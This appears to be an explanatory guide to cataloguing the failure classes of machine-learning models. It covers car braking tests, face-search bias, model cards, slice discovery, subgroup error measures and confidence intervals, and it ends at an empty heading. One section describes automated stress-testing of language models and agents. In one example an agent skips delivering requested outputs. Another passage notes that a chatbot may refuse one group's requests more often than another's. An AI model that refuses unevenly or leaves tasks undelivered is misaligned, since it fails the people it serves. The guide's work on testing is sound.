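# Documenting the known failure classes of machine-learning models

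## What a failure class is and where it is recorded

A failure class is a kind of input on which a particular machine-learning model performs poorly. For example, a face-matching program may confuse people from a group that rarely appeared in its training photographs, and a speech recogniser that works well in English may do badly in Swahili. Developers, and sometimes outside testers, record a model's failure classes in a list called a failure catalogue. Buyers need this list because average accuracy, the figure sellers often quote, does not show which kinds of input produce the errors.

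In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring association AAA tested four recent car models that brake automatically for pedestrians, driving them at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road. Over 80 runs, by day and by night, with the dummy in ordinary or high-visibility clothing, the cars avoided it 62 times, or 78%. The Toyota Camry never hit it. The Honda Accord avoided it in all ten daytime runs, in two of five at night, and in none of five at night when the dummy wore a road worker's fluorescent and reflective outfit. In those last five runs the Accord neither warned the driver nor braked. A road-maintenance firm choosing cars by the overall 78% would not learn of this failure. Performance at night matters because about 77% of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened then.

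Crash records for slightly older cars show a similar split. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared identical cars with and without the feature. Cars with the feature had a 27% lower pedestrian crash rate. In a smaller set of nearly 650 crashes with lighting details, the odds of a crash were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under artificial light, but no lower on unlit roads at night.

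### The definition and its neighbours

A failure class is a describable kind of input or situation in which a model errs markedly more often, or more harmfully, than it does overall. The description must let someone who has never seen the model's errors decide whether a new input belongs. "At night, without streetlights" meets this test, but "images that are hard for the model" fails it because applying it requires knowing how the model performs. Showing that errors are more frequent requires the error rates both inside the class and overall, which means counting successes as well as failures. A class with an ordinary error rate still qualifies if its errors are more harmful. For example, a program that transcribes prescriptions may misread opioid doses no more often than vitamin doses, but opioid doses belong in the catalogue because misreading them does more harm.

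The definition also ties the class to one model. At night the Chevrolet Malibu did better when the dummy wore reflective clothing (three of five runs) than when it wore ordinary clothing (one of five), so "reflective clothing at night" is a candidate for the Accord's catalogue but not for every car's. It is only a candidate because the Accord's night results, two of five with ordinary clothing and none of five with reflective, could easily differ by chance. The Accord's drop from ten of ten by day to two of ten at night is hard to put down to chance.

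Association alone does not establish a failure class either. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a study by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, examined 7,447 injury crashes in which the front of a car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. It found that cars with pedestrian braking were over-represented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. The software may be worse at recognising teenagers, but teenagers may also step into the road when no brake could stop the car in time. The crash data also did not record whether the system was switched on. So far, the finding is only a good reason to run a test.

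Several related terms have different meanings, and one event illustrates most of them. In October 2025 a security system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp bag as a possible firearm. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student, as Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. The flag was an error, meaning one wrong output for one input. The handcuffing was plausibly an incident. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, proposes defining an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to health and violations of rights. School safety officials had quickly established that there was no weapon, but the search went ahead anyway, so part of the cause was human and would not appear in a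 list of the model's errors.

In the same scheme, a hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The Accord's misses on a closed track hurt nobody, but the same misses would be a hazard on a public road. A failure class is the persistent weakness behind such events, and a model can have one for years before it harms anyone. A general limitation differs from a failure class in that it applies to every input. For example, a system that can only brake cannot steer around a pedestrian in any light, so no way of dividing up the test data would reveal that limitation.

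### Four examples against the definition

A failure class can be a subgroup on which a model makes more errors. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the matching algorithm reports that over 99% of searches returned a match when the database held the right person. But the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for someone absent from the database that still return a candidate, differed by group. At a lower setting of the system, it was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to a news report held in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

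Searches for Black women form a failure class. "Searches for Black people" would be a worse entry, because its 5.5% rate understates the problem for women and overstates it for men, though the rate for men was still ten times the rate for white people. The entry should also give the setting, because at the setting police actually use, the government reports a difference only "in a limited set of circumstances".

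Unlit roads at night qualify as a failure class on the IIHS figures for cars of model years 2017 to 2020, but it is less clear whether they still do for newer cars. The four models in the AAA tests avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing in 12 of 20 night runs, while their 2019 predecessors avoided it in none of 16. A larger crash study, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), estimated the overall reduction in crashes at 9%, with a confidence interval (the range of true values compatible with the measured one, given the sample size) of 3 to 14%. It found no difference by light condition, but it had only about 4,100 relevant crashes of equipped cars, and its analysts warned that this may have been too few to detect one.

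A failure class can be a language. Suppose a helpline chatbot answers 94% of questions correctly in English and 71% in Swahili. Swahili is then a failure class, provided the two sets of questions are equally hard and the graders are equally competent in both languages. "Languages other than English" would be a bad entry even if the average across them were low, because the chatbot might do as well in German as in English, and the entry would needlessly deter a German buyer.

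The crisp bag error does not yet meet the frequency part of the definition, because it is a single event and nobody has reported how many crisp bags passed the same cameras without an alarm. Education Week (2026) described the same event five months later in an article on school weapons detection, so it does not add a second case. To test the frequency, somebody would have to carry a few hundred crumpled packets past the cameras and compare the alarm rate with that for other harmless objects. In the meantime, a provisional entry marked "rate unknown" would be sensible, because the one known error ended with armed police.

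### The basic error measures

Most detectors produce a score for each input and report a detection when the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. The invented figures below are for a gun detector that examines 10,000 objects in people's hands, ten of which are guns.

| | Gun | Harmless object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
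| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of objects that are guns, is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The miss rate, the share of guns that the system fails to flag, is 1 in 10, or 10%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags, is 100 in 9,990, or about 1%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9 in 109, or about 8%. Overall accuracy is 99%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

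Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more guns. If a stricter setting flags seven guns and 20 harmless objects, precision rises from 8% to 26% and the false positive rate falls to 0.2%, but the miss rate rises to 30%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which no setting on the machine controls, so precision measured in one place is a poor guide to precision in another. If the original detector were used in a customs store where one object in ten is a gun, and its miss and false positive rates stayed the same, it would make 900 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, a precision of 91%.

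People on different sides of a system want different errors kept low. Those who run a surveillance system tend to worry about misses, while those it watches worry about false alarms. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to use a face search system with a known bias against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An author who gives only one of the two error rates in a catalogue entry favours one side, perhaps without noticing.

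### Where developers write failures down

The fullest record is usually the internal issue tracker, where the software team lists known bugs, each with the input that triggered it, the model version and the name of whoever is working on it. Outsiders seldom see the tracker and get only a selection of the known failures through other documents. A model card is a short public document on a model's intended uses, measured performance and limitations. Cloud providers such as Amazon publish service cards, which give similar information about models that customers rent over the internet. Developers of large language models publish system cards, which are usually much longer, cover the model together with its safeguards, and discuss misuse at length. Instructions for use accompany a finished product, such as a medical device, and should warn the operator of conditions in which the output is unreliable.

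A failure can stay in the private record for a long time. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, commissioned the face-search tests with its partners in the winter of 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, wrote in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

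### The model card and its factors

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card at a conference in January 2019. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) objected that systematic errors were discovered only after release, when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. The documentation for such systems, if any, would not have warned her. Other industries had faced similar problems. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets on performance under different test conditions. Crash testers started using dummies with female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

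The proposed card runs to one or two pages under nine headings. The heading that bears most on failure classes is "factors", the properties along which performance may vary, and the paper sorts these into three kinds:

- groups, which for models that deal with people means those who share a characteristic such as age, sex or skin type;
- instrumentation, such as the camera, lens or microphone and its settings;
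- environment, such as light or humidity.

The police and car examples fit this scheme easily, but the crisp bag fits badly because the card's author has to name the "foreseeable" factors in advance, and nobody foresaw a crisp bag. A catalogue also needs a way to identify failure classes by working back from observed errors.

A model card must also list the factors that seem relevant separately from those that were evaluated, and explain any difference. In the sample card that Mitchell and colleagues drew up for a smile detector, the relevant factors are gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The results cover only gender and age, because no public dataset of smiling faces had labels for the rest. A buyer can see from the two lists that the other six factors were not tested.

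Results should then appear for each factor alone and for factors in combination, with confidence intervals where possible. The smile detector missed many smiles among men as a whole, while among older men an unusually large share of the faces it labeled "smiling" were not smiling. The argument for combinations comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's account of a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for factory work were all men. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people.

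Following this advice in full takes a lot of test data. Eight factors with two values each make 256 combinations, and a test set of 10,000 images spread evenly over them leaves about 39 in each, too few to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, so somebody has to choose which combinations to measure. The results also go out of date. The first version of a toxic-comment scorer in the paper's other sample card did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version did much better, so an entry without a version number soon becomes misleading.

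Compiling a catalogue takes six steps, in this order. The compiler finds candidate classes, measures how far performance drops in each, and writes the entries. Whoever is responsible for the product then decides whether to deploy the model and under what restrictions. After that, the compiler estimates the remainder, which is the probability that the next failure will belong to an unlisted class, and updates the catalogue whenever the model, its settings or its users change.

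## Finding candidate failure classes

A candidate failure class is a description, such as "people who are kneeling", of cases where someone suspects the model has a high error rate but has not yet checked. A team can get candidates from a checklist of conditions, errors that people read and sort by hand, test sentences built on templates, software that searches for clusters of errors, testers who try to make the model fail, and complaints during a trial. It makes sense to use these sources in that order, because a checklist takes almost no effort and a trial needs a working product. All six produce some false candidates, so the team should check each candidate against data before writing an entry.

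### Checklists

Someone who knows the model's intended use can write a checklist without any test results, by listing the people, equipment and surroundings the model will encounter. These are the three kinds of factor in a model card. For a camera that warns forklift drivers about people on foot, the list might include night shifts, dusty lenses, reflective vests and workers kneeling behind pallets. Writing it takes perhaps a day, much of it spent talking to people who work in the warehouse.

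Lists of likely failures drawn from general knowledge can do surprisingly well. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a short description of an object-detection task and asked it to list conditions in which a detector might fail. They also had models derive conditions from captions of the test images. They scored the results against 21 failure classes that three computer-vision researchers had defined after studying the errors of real detectors. The score, precision at 10, is the share of the ten images best matching a discovered description that belong to the failure class. The conditions drawn from general knowledge scored 0.62, those derived from the images scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. The comparison may overstate how well checklists work, since experts studying errors are likely to recognise the difficulties that textbooks commonly mention.

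A checklist leaves out anything nobody thought of, such as the crisp bag. It also doesn't show which conditions this particular model fails under, so every item still needs to be tested.

### Sorting errors by hand

The next step is to draw a random sample of the model's errors, read them, write a short note on each and group similar errors. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, a 2026 study of 705 user-reported problems with open-source language models, describes a careful version of this procedure. Two people independently read a fifth of the reports and noted possible categories. The team then arranged the categories into a hierarchy and tested it on unseen reports until no new categories appeared. Two people labelled each report.

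*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which examines models that read text from images, gives its sorters useful rules for categorizing failures. A category should be specific enough to separate distinct failures but general enough to cover several cases, without overlapping an existing category. Sorters should classify an error by its main cause and ignore the symptoms that follow from it.

Reading a model's apparent errors often shows that some are correct answers. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), a language model graded 1,500 outputs of a system that predicts repairs from claims, and researchers read the 81 with low grades. Many of the 81 were correct answers in different words or at a different level of detail. The real errors included omitted repairs, wrong actions and wrong parts, and no type dominated. If the team had trusted the grades, it might have catalogued a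 weakness of the grader as a failure of the repair system.

The main drawback is the time required. If two people each spend two minutes on an error, 200 errors take them a combined 13 hours or so. A sample that small can also miss rare classes. A class that produces 1% of the errors has a 13% chance of not appearing among the 200. And because the sample contains no successes, a large group of similar errors may only mean that the test data contained many inputs of that kind.

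### Template tests

With text models, a tester can also write new inputs from templates. A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "I had dinner with my ___ neighbour", which the tester fills with "deaf", "Muslim", "elderly" and so on. A classifier of toxic comments should rate every version harmless. Because only one word changes, any change in the rating must come from that word. Twenty templates and fifty words make 1,000 tests, which a computer can run in minutes.

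HateCheck, a public test suite of this kind, has 3,728 comments about seven groups of people. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested a popular hate-speech classifier on it. The classifier labelled 69% of all the comments correctly, but only 53% of those about trans people and 47% of those about disabled people. Both sets of comments are good candidates for that classifier's catalogue.

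Template tests are good at exposing sensitivity to particular words, but they cover only the weaknesses that somebody thought to write a template for. Real comments have misspellings, sarcasm and context that template sentences usually lack. A classifier may fail on a template sentence that hardly anyone would write, or pass the template tests and still fail on real comments.

### Automated slice discovery

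Sorting errors by hand is slow when there are thousands, and test data often has no labels for the property that matters. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. The models then miss collapsed lungs in patients without drains, who have not yet been treated and most need the diagnosis. If nobody recorded which X-rays show a drain, no query of the test data will find this slice.

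Slice discovery is software that looks for such groups without being told what to look for. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, defined the target formally. Let X be an input, Y its correct label, h the model and ℓ a performance measure such as accuracy, where higher is better. Let S be 1 for inputs in the slice and 0 for all others. The model shows degraded performance on the slice if

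E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

where E stands for the average. In words, average performance inside the slice is worse than outside it by more than a margin ε, which depends on the application. For their trained models, Eyuboglu and colleagues used accuracy and a margin of ten percentage points. They also required the slice to match a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. This is close to the definition of a failure class used here, but it compares the slice with the remaining data instead of with the overall average, and it takes no account of harm.

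Domino, the software, then works in three steps:

1. Embed the inputs. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. Domino uses a network that learned from images paired with text, so it can turn a phrase into the same kind of list.
2. Cluster them. An algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction from the model. Using the labels and predictions tends to separate the collapsed lungs that the model missed from those that it found.
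3. Describe each cluster in words. The software looks for phrases whose embeddings lie close to those of the images in the cluster, and offers them as a description.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in the training data, some arose from a misleading correlation like the chest drain, and some had unreliable labels. The cases used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

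Slice discovery takes little human time except to interpret the clusters, but it needs labelled test data and can only find slices that the data contains. *FailureAtlas* (2025) argues that methods that tag each image with attributes such as "night" or "indoors", then search for tags associated with errors, are also limited to what is in the data. If the test data has no photos of a forklift aisle in fog, neither approach will produce "fog" as a candidate.

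### Why a convincing cluster can mislead

Most slice discovery software leaves the last step to people, who look at a cluster and decide what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's conclusions about the model are correct. The researchers trained a model to detect everyday objects in photographs and picked five of those objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two slice discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 clusters of images. As a baseline, the researchers made another 20 groups from images picked at random from the model's errors.

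Fifteen computer-science students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 of the 60 groups, without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they looked at 20 images and wrote a hypothesis describing the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each group. The researchers then searched the test data for images that fitted each description, whether or not the model had got them right. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

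| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Using software can therefore work better than reading through errors in no particular order, but even with Domino, about one in four hypotheses was wrong.

It was also hard to tell which hypotheses were wrong. Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how many of a cluster's images fitted a description and whether the hypothesis was correct. For the two programs' clusters, 60% of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, against 61% of all hypotheses. Viewers also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

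The likely reason is the way the software selects images. Suppose a test set has 300 photographs of trains in snow, and the model misses 10% of trains in any weather, including 30 of the snowy ones. Software that looks for similar images with many errors may put 20 of those 30 in a cluster. "Trains in snow" describes the cluster accurately, but the model does no worse in snow. The cluster is misleading because it leaves out the 270 snowy trains that the model detected.

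### Checking a description with semantic slicing

The remedy is to collect all the inputs that fit the description, including those the model handled correctly, and work out the error rate. A keyword search is seldom enough to find them. In one set of hotel reviews, Yang and colleagues found that searching for "location" caught only 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location. A longer list with phrases such as "walk" and "close to" caught 65%, but they had to read a good part of those reviews first to find the phrases.

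Semantic slicing uses a language model to find the items in a dataset that match a user's description. The software turns the description into a question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?", and the model answers yes or no for each item. Yang and colleagues estimated that collecting one slice from 6,000 comments with their tool, SemSlicer, would cost between $0.26 and $9.56, depending on the settings, compared with $432 for hiring people online to do the same work.

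The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets. A classifier did significantly worse than average on seven of those slices. Although SemSlicer's slices were often inaccurate, it identified all seven and raised one false alarm, using a fully automatic setting that cost about $1.70 per slice. Four slices seemed to include many irrelevant comments, but when the researchers read 40 of these supposed mistakes, they judged that 24 did belong and that the human labellers had missed them.

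Inaccurate slices do distort the measured error rate, because ordinary inputs that slip in usually pull it towards the average. In five of the seven weak slices, the classifier looked better on SemSlicer's version than on the true one, by up to five percentage points. A team should therefore check a sample of the yes and no answers by hand before quoting a figure. If a slice is hard to describe, a person can instead mark a few examples as in or out and use software that learns from them to sort the rest. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tried this on toxic comments, using as few as 2% of the labels.

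Checking the texts in a slice can also lead a researcher to revise its description. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, and got a more useful slice by asking for those.

### What newer methods have improved

Since Domino, the clearest measured progress has been in recovering slices that researchers already know about. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that searches directly for groups of images that are close together and that the model handles badly. On Domino's benchmark, the method raised precision at 10 from 52.5% to 61.1% for rare slices, and from 36.2% to 47.4% for slices caused by misleading correlations.

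Language models have also shortened the list that people have to read. Zhang and colleagues' method produced 102 descriptions in plain language, of which 74% related to a known failure class, and together they covered 90% of the known classes. The tagging method that the researchers used for comparison produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% related to a known class, and together they covered 71% of the classes. A language model judged which descriptions matched. Part of the gain comes from the ability of sentences to express things that tags cannot, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck".

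The method also checks each description automatically. A second model scores how well each object in the test images fits the description, and the software keeps the description only if errors become more common as the fit gets closer. "Very distant cars" failed this check, although it sounds like an obvious weakness. "Cars severely hidden by trees" had too few examples to reach a conclusion.

Some researchers have tried to cluster errors by cause as well as by appearance. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups errors by the training examples that most affected them. The accompanying software can also search for groups that meet a rule, such as having more than 50 examples and accuracy below 60%. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argued in *CB-SLICE* that an outside language model describing a cluster may name the wrong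 cause, because it has no access to how the tested model reached its answers. They worked with models that first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then derive a diagnosis from them. Changing one concept and checking whether the diagnosis changes shows which concept matters. This gives better evidence about causes, but only for models built this way.

Progress is less clear when language models must both explain and group the errors, as people do when sorting by hand. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' explanations of 297 errors from 12 datasets with human explanations. The strongest models agreed with the human explanation in about two thirds of cases, but agreement for one of them, GPT-4o, ranged from 94% on one task to 19% on another. The models' groupings agreed only weakly with the human ones. On a scale where 1 means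 identical groups and 0 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for conventional clustering.

The mistakes matter for a catalogue because they tended to hide unusual causes. In one case the question was ambiguous and the system's answer was correct, but GPT-4o blamed the answer for lacking an expected term. The models in that comparison are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The task is also easier when the categories already exist. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, human experts, GPT-5.2 and a Claude model all chose the same category for 68% of 50 errors.

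Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to sort about 7,000 errors, made by 83 models on 35 datasets, into 17 categories, which covered 95% of the errors. Another model checked the labels and preferred the assigned category 92% of the time, but the only alternative was a category picked at random, so guessing would have scored 50%. One finding useful for compiling a checklist is that the second most common category was leaving out something the user had asked for, which researchers have paid little attention to.

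But most of these 17 categories are not failure classes. "Computation error", for example, describes the model's answer rather than the question. To get a candidate, the team has to ask which inputs lead to computation errors, and might arrive at "questions that require currency conversion".

Language models are therefore worth using for a first draft of the piles, but people should still read a sample from each pile and everything that fits nowhere. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* sorted all its reports by hand, partly out of concern that a model would force new kinds of failure into familiar categories. It also remains uncertain whether the newer methods lead people to more true conclusions, as Johnson and colleagues asked, since a better score only shows that a method is better at recovering known slices.

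### Testers who try to make the model fail

Apart from templates, the methods described so far depend on existing data. A tester can create new cases, for example by photographing a worker lying under a pallet truck or asking a chatbot the same question in three dialects. Good testers follow up on what they find, so one odd error can quickly become a well-described candidate failure class. This testing takes days of skilled work, and the results depend on who does it.

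*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) argues that human biases limit which failures people find. It instead trains a second model to write questions for the first and adapt them to the weaknesses it uncovers. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automates both writing new questions and grouping the resulting failures. Models with higher error rates also tended to have more groups of failures, so a weaker model may need a longer catalogue.

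*ProbeAgent* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Suppose an agent analyses data but never saves the spreadsheet it was asked for, and on another task queries a database but never exports the result. Both errors may belong to one class, in which the agent finishes the computation without delivering the output. The paper's system writes new tasks that should trigger the same error and runs the agent on them to see whether the error recurs.

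The failure rate among a tester's attempts does not show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because testers, whether people or programs, choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures. Ten failures in twelve attempts make a strong candidate, but to measure the rate the team still needs inputs that nobody picked for their difficulty.

### Complaints from pilots

A pilot, a limited trial with real users, exposes the model to inputs that neither the team nor its testers thought of. A pilot could have caught the crisp bag error if staff had logged every alarm and nobody had called the police based on an alarm alone. Pilots are expensive because they need a working product, people to supervise them and some way to protect users from the model's errors.

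Complaints reveal some of those errors more often than others. A guard who has to walk across a school for every false alarm will soon complain, but nobody complains about a gun that the cameras missed, because nobody knows about it. Someone who gets a fluent but wrong answer from a helpline chatbot may believe it and so not complain. People who find the product useless may stop using it without saying why, and if they mostly speak one language, that language will hardly appear among the complaints. It helps to review a random sample of the pilot's inputs, including those that caused no complaint, and to ask people why they stopped using the product.

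### From 200 errors to three candidates

Suppose the developer of the forklift camera tests it on 4,000 images that each show one person, and the results list 200 misses. Two readers go through them, with a language model drafting a one-line note on each. They find that 24 are labelling mistakes, such as a coat on a hook that someone had marked as a person. Of the other 176, 48 show people crouching or kneeling, 41 show people more than 20 metres away, and 33 show people partly hidden by shelving. The remaining 54 form small groups or fit no group.

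The team checks its three candidates on another 5,000 images that nobody has looked at, because a description written to fit one set of errors tends to look good on that set. For each description, a model that can interpret images answers a yes-or-no question about every image. A team member checks 100 of these answers per description, and also checks the labels on the images that the camera missed.

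| Description | Errors in the first set | Matching images in the second set | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching or kneeling | 48 | 260 | 52 | 20% |
| More than 20 metres away | 41 | 1,100 | 48 | 4.4% |
| Partly hidden by shelving | 33 | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| All images | 176 | 5,000 | 225 | 4.5% |

Distance fails the check. It produced the second-largest group of errors, but only because so many people in the images are far away. Distant people account for 23% of the errors in the first set and 22% of the people in the second. The other two candidates go on to the next stage, where the team works out how precise their miss rates are and whether chance could explain the difference.

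With the ten-point margin from the Domino experiments, "crouching or kneeling" would qualify but "partly hidden by shelving" would not. With the 20-point margin that Johnson and colleagues used, neither would. Margins that large make sense for a model that is often wrong, but for a safety alarm that misses 4.5% of people overall, a group that it misses 12% of the time deserves an entry.

The team should also record that it tested distance, with the numbers and the 20-metre cut-off. Otherwise somebody will probably notice the same group of faraway people a year later and repeat the work. With those details, the team can still consider a narrower candidate, since the camera could do badly beyond 40 metres if only a few of the 1,100 people were that far away.

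## Measuring a performance drop in a subgroup

Once a team has a candidate failure class, it has to measure how much worse the model does there and how much of the difference could be due to chance. This is hardest for subgroups, which are slices defined by a property of the people concerned, because they are often small and the team may not know who belongs to them. The procedure has six steps: choose the groups, label the test cases, fix the error measure and the threshold, compute the gap, state its uncertainty, and check whether something other than group membership explains it.

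### Choosing the groups

The developer usually picks the groups, because it has the test data, and there is a conventional list to start from. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published tests of radiology products for results by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. Results by those three characteristics would not have exposed the collapsed-lung models that relied on chest drains, because the patients at risk were the untreated ones, whatever their age or sex. A radiologist could have suggested that group. People who know the work and people likely to be harmed by the errors should therefore add to the developer's list before anyone sees the results. A developer who chooses the groups afterwards can make a gap disappear, for example by moving an age limit from 80 to 85.

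Groups can also be too broad or too narrow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition, uses eight groups in its search tests, one for each combination of two sexes and four regions of birth. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that the agency pools Ghana, Nigeria and several neighbours into West Africa to get enough photographs. NIST keeps East and South Asia separate because "Asia" would combine people who look too different.

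### When group labels are missing

NIST has no records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead, and picks countries with little recent migration from other continents. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, which tested a model that detects obstructive lung disease on chest X-rays, inferred ethnicity from surnames. Such substitutes tend to make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the true error rate is 12% in a group and 5% outside it, and one in five people whom a surname list places in the group does not belong to it. The group's measured error rate is then 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 5% = 10.6%, so the measured gap is a fifth smaller than the true gap of seven points.

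Sometimes a team can label a property closer to the likely cause of the drop. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled faces by skin type rather than race because people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones, and because racial categories vary between countries. A dermatologist chose the final label for each face on a six-point scale.

European data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health, with exceptions that need a lawyer's advice. A team that cannot lawfully hold group labels can recruit volunteers who state their group and consent to the test. It can also use an outside tester such as NIST, which runs developers' algorithms on photographs it keeps private and publishes the error rates. People who decline to state their group should stay in the results as "unknown", because they may differ from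 those who answer.

### Fixing the measure and the threshold

The team should decide how it will count errors before it compares groups. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a small language model write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and counted stereotyped keywords. The rate was above 5%, a level that a typical audit would flag, for all four groups when the prompts asked the model to continue a story, but for none when they asked for a personnel memo. An auditor who tried only one kind of prompt could honestly have reported either result. The researchers also warn against discarding refusals, since doing so would make a chatbot that refuses one group's requests more often appear to treat everyone alike.

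For a detector, the team should report each subgroup's false positive and false negative rates at the threshold the product will use. The gap between subgroups can depend on the threshold, as it did in the British police's face searches.

### The gap and its uncertainty

Suppose a hospital tests a program that looks for broken bones on X-rays of 10,000 patients. The program is right about 9,500 of them, or 95%. Among the 200 patients over 85, it is right about 176, or 88%. (Accuracy lumps misses and false alarms together, and is used here only to keep the arithmetic short.)

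For the other 9,800 patients, the program is right 9,324 times, or 95.1%. If it had done equally well for the over-85s, its overall accuracy would have been 95.1% instead of 95.0%, so the older group's error rate, though more than double that of the other patients, barely changes the average.

The 88% is an estimate, since a different 200 patients would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, has the limits

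(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.88 and n = 200, the limits are 82.8% and 91.8%. The program's true accuracy for the over-85s could therefore be anywhere from about 83% to 92%, but 95% is hard to reconcile with the data. A similar calculation puts the gap between the over-85s and everyone else at 3 to 12 percentage points.

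For the forklift camera, the formula gives a miss rate of 16% to 25% for people crouching or kneeling and 9% to 16% for people partly hidden by shelving. Both ranges are well above the camera's overall rate of 4.5%, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Ten photographs of each of 20 people are not 200 independent cases, because a model that misreads a face once will probably misread it again. The lung study avoided this mistake by resampling whole patients instead of single X-rays to compute its intervals.

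The sample size for a miss rate is the number of positive cases, which can be far smaller than the number of cases in the group. *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* tested software that judges whether an eye disease is active by comparing scans from two clinic visits. The software was right about 27 of 31 pairs of visits by Asian patients, or 87%, against 80% for white patients. But the disease was active in only six of those 31 pairs, and the software missed one. The Wilson interval for one miss in six runs from 3% to 56%, so the study shows almost nothing about how often the software misses active disease in Asian patients.

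A program with a perfect score can also have a true error rate above zero. Suppose the bone program makes no mistakes on 60 children under five. If its true error rate for such children were q, the chance of 60 correct answers would be (1 − q)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when q is 4.9%, so the true error rate could still be nearly 5%, about the same as for patients in general. When a test finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that an error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an error.

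### Testing many groups at once

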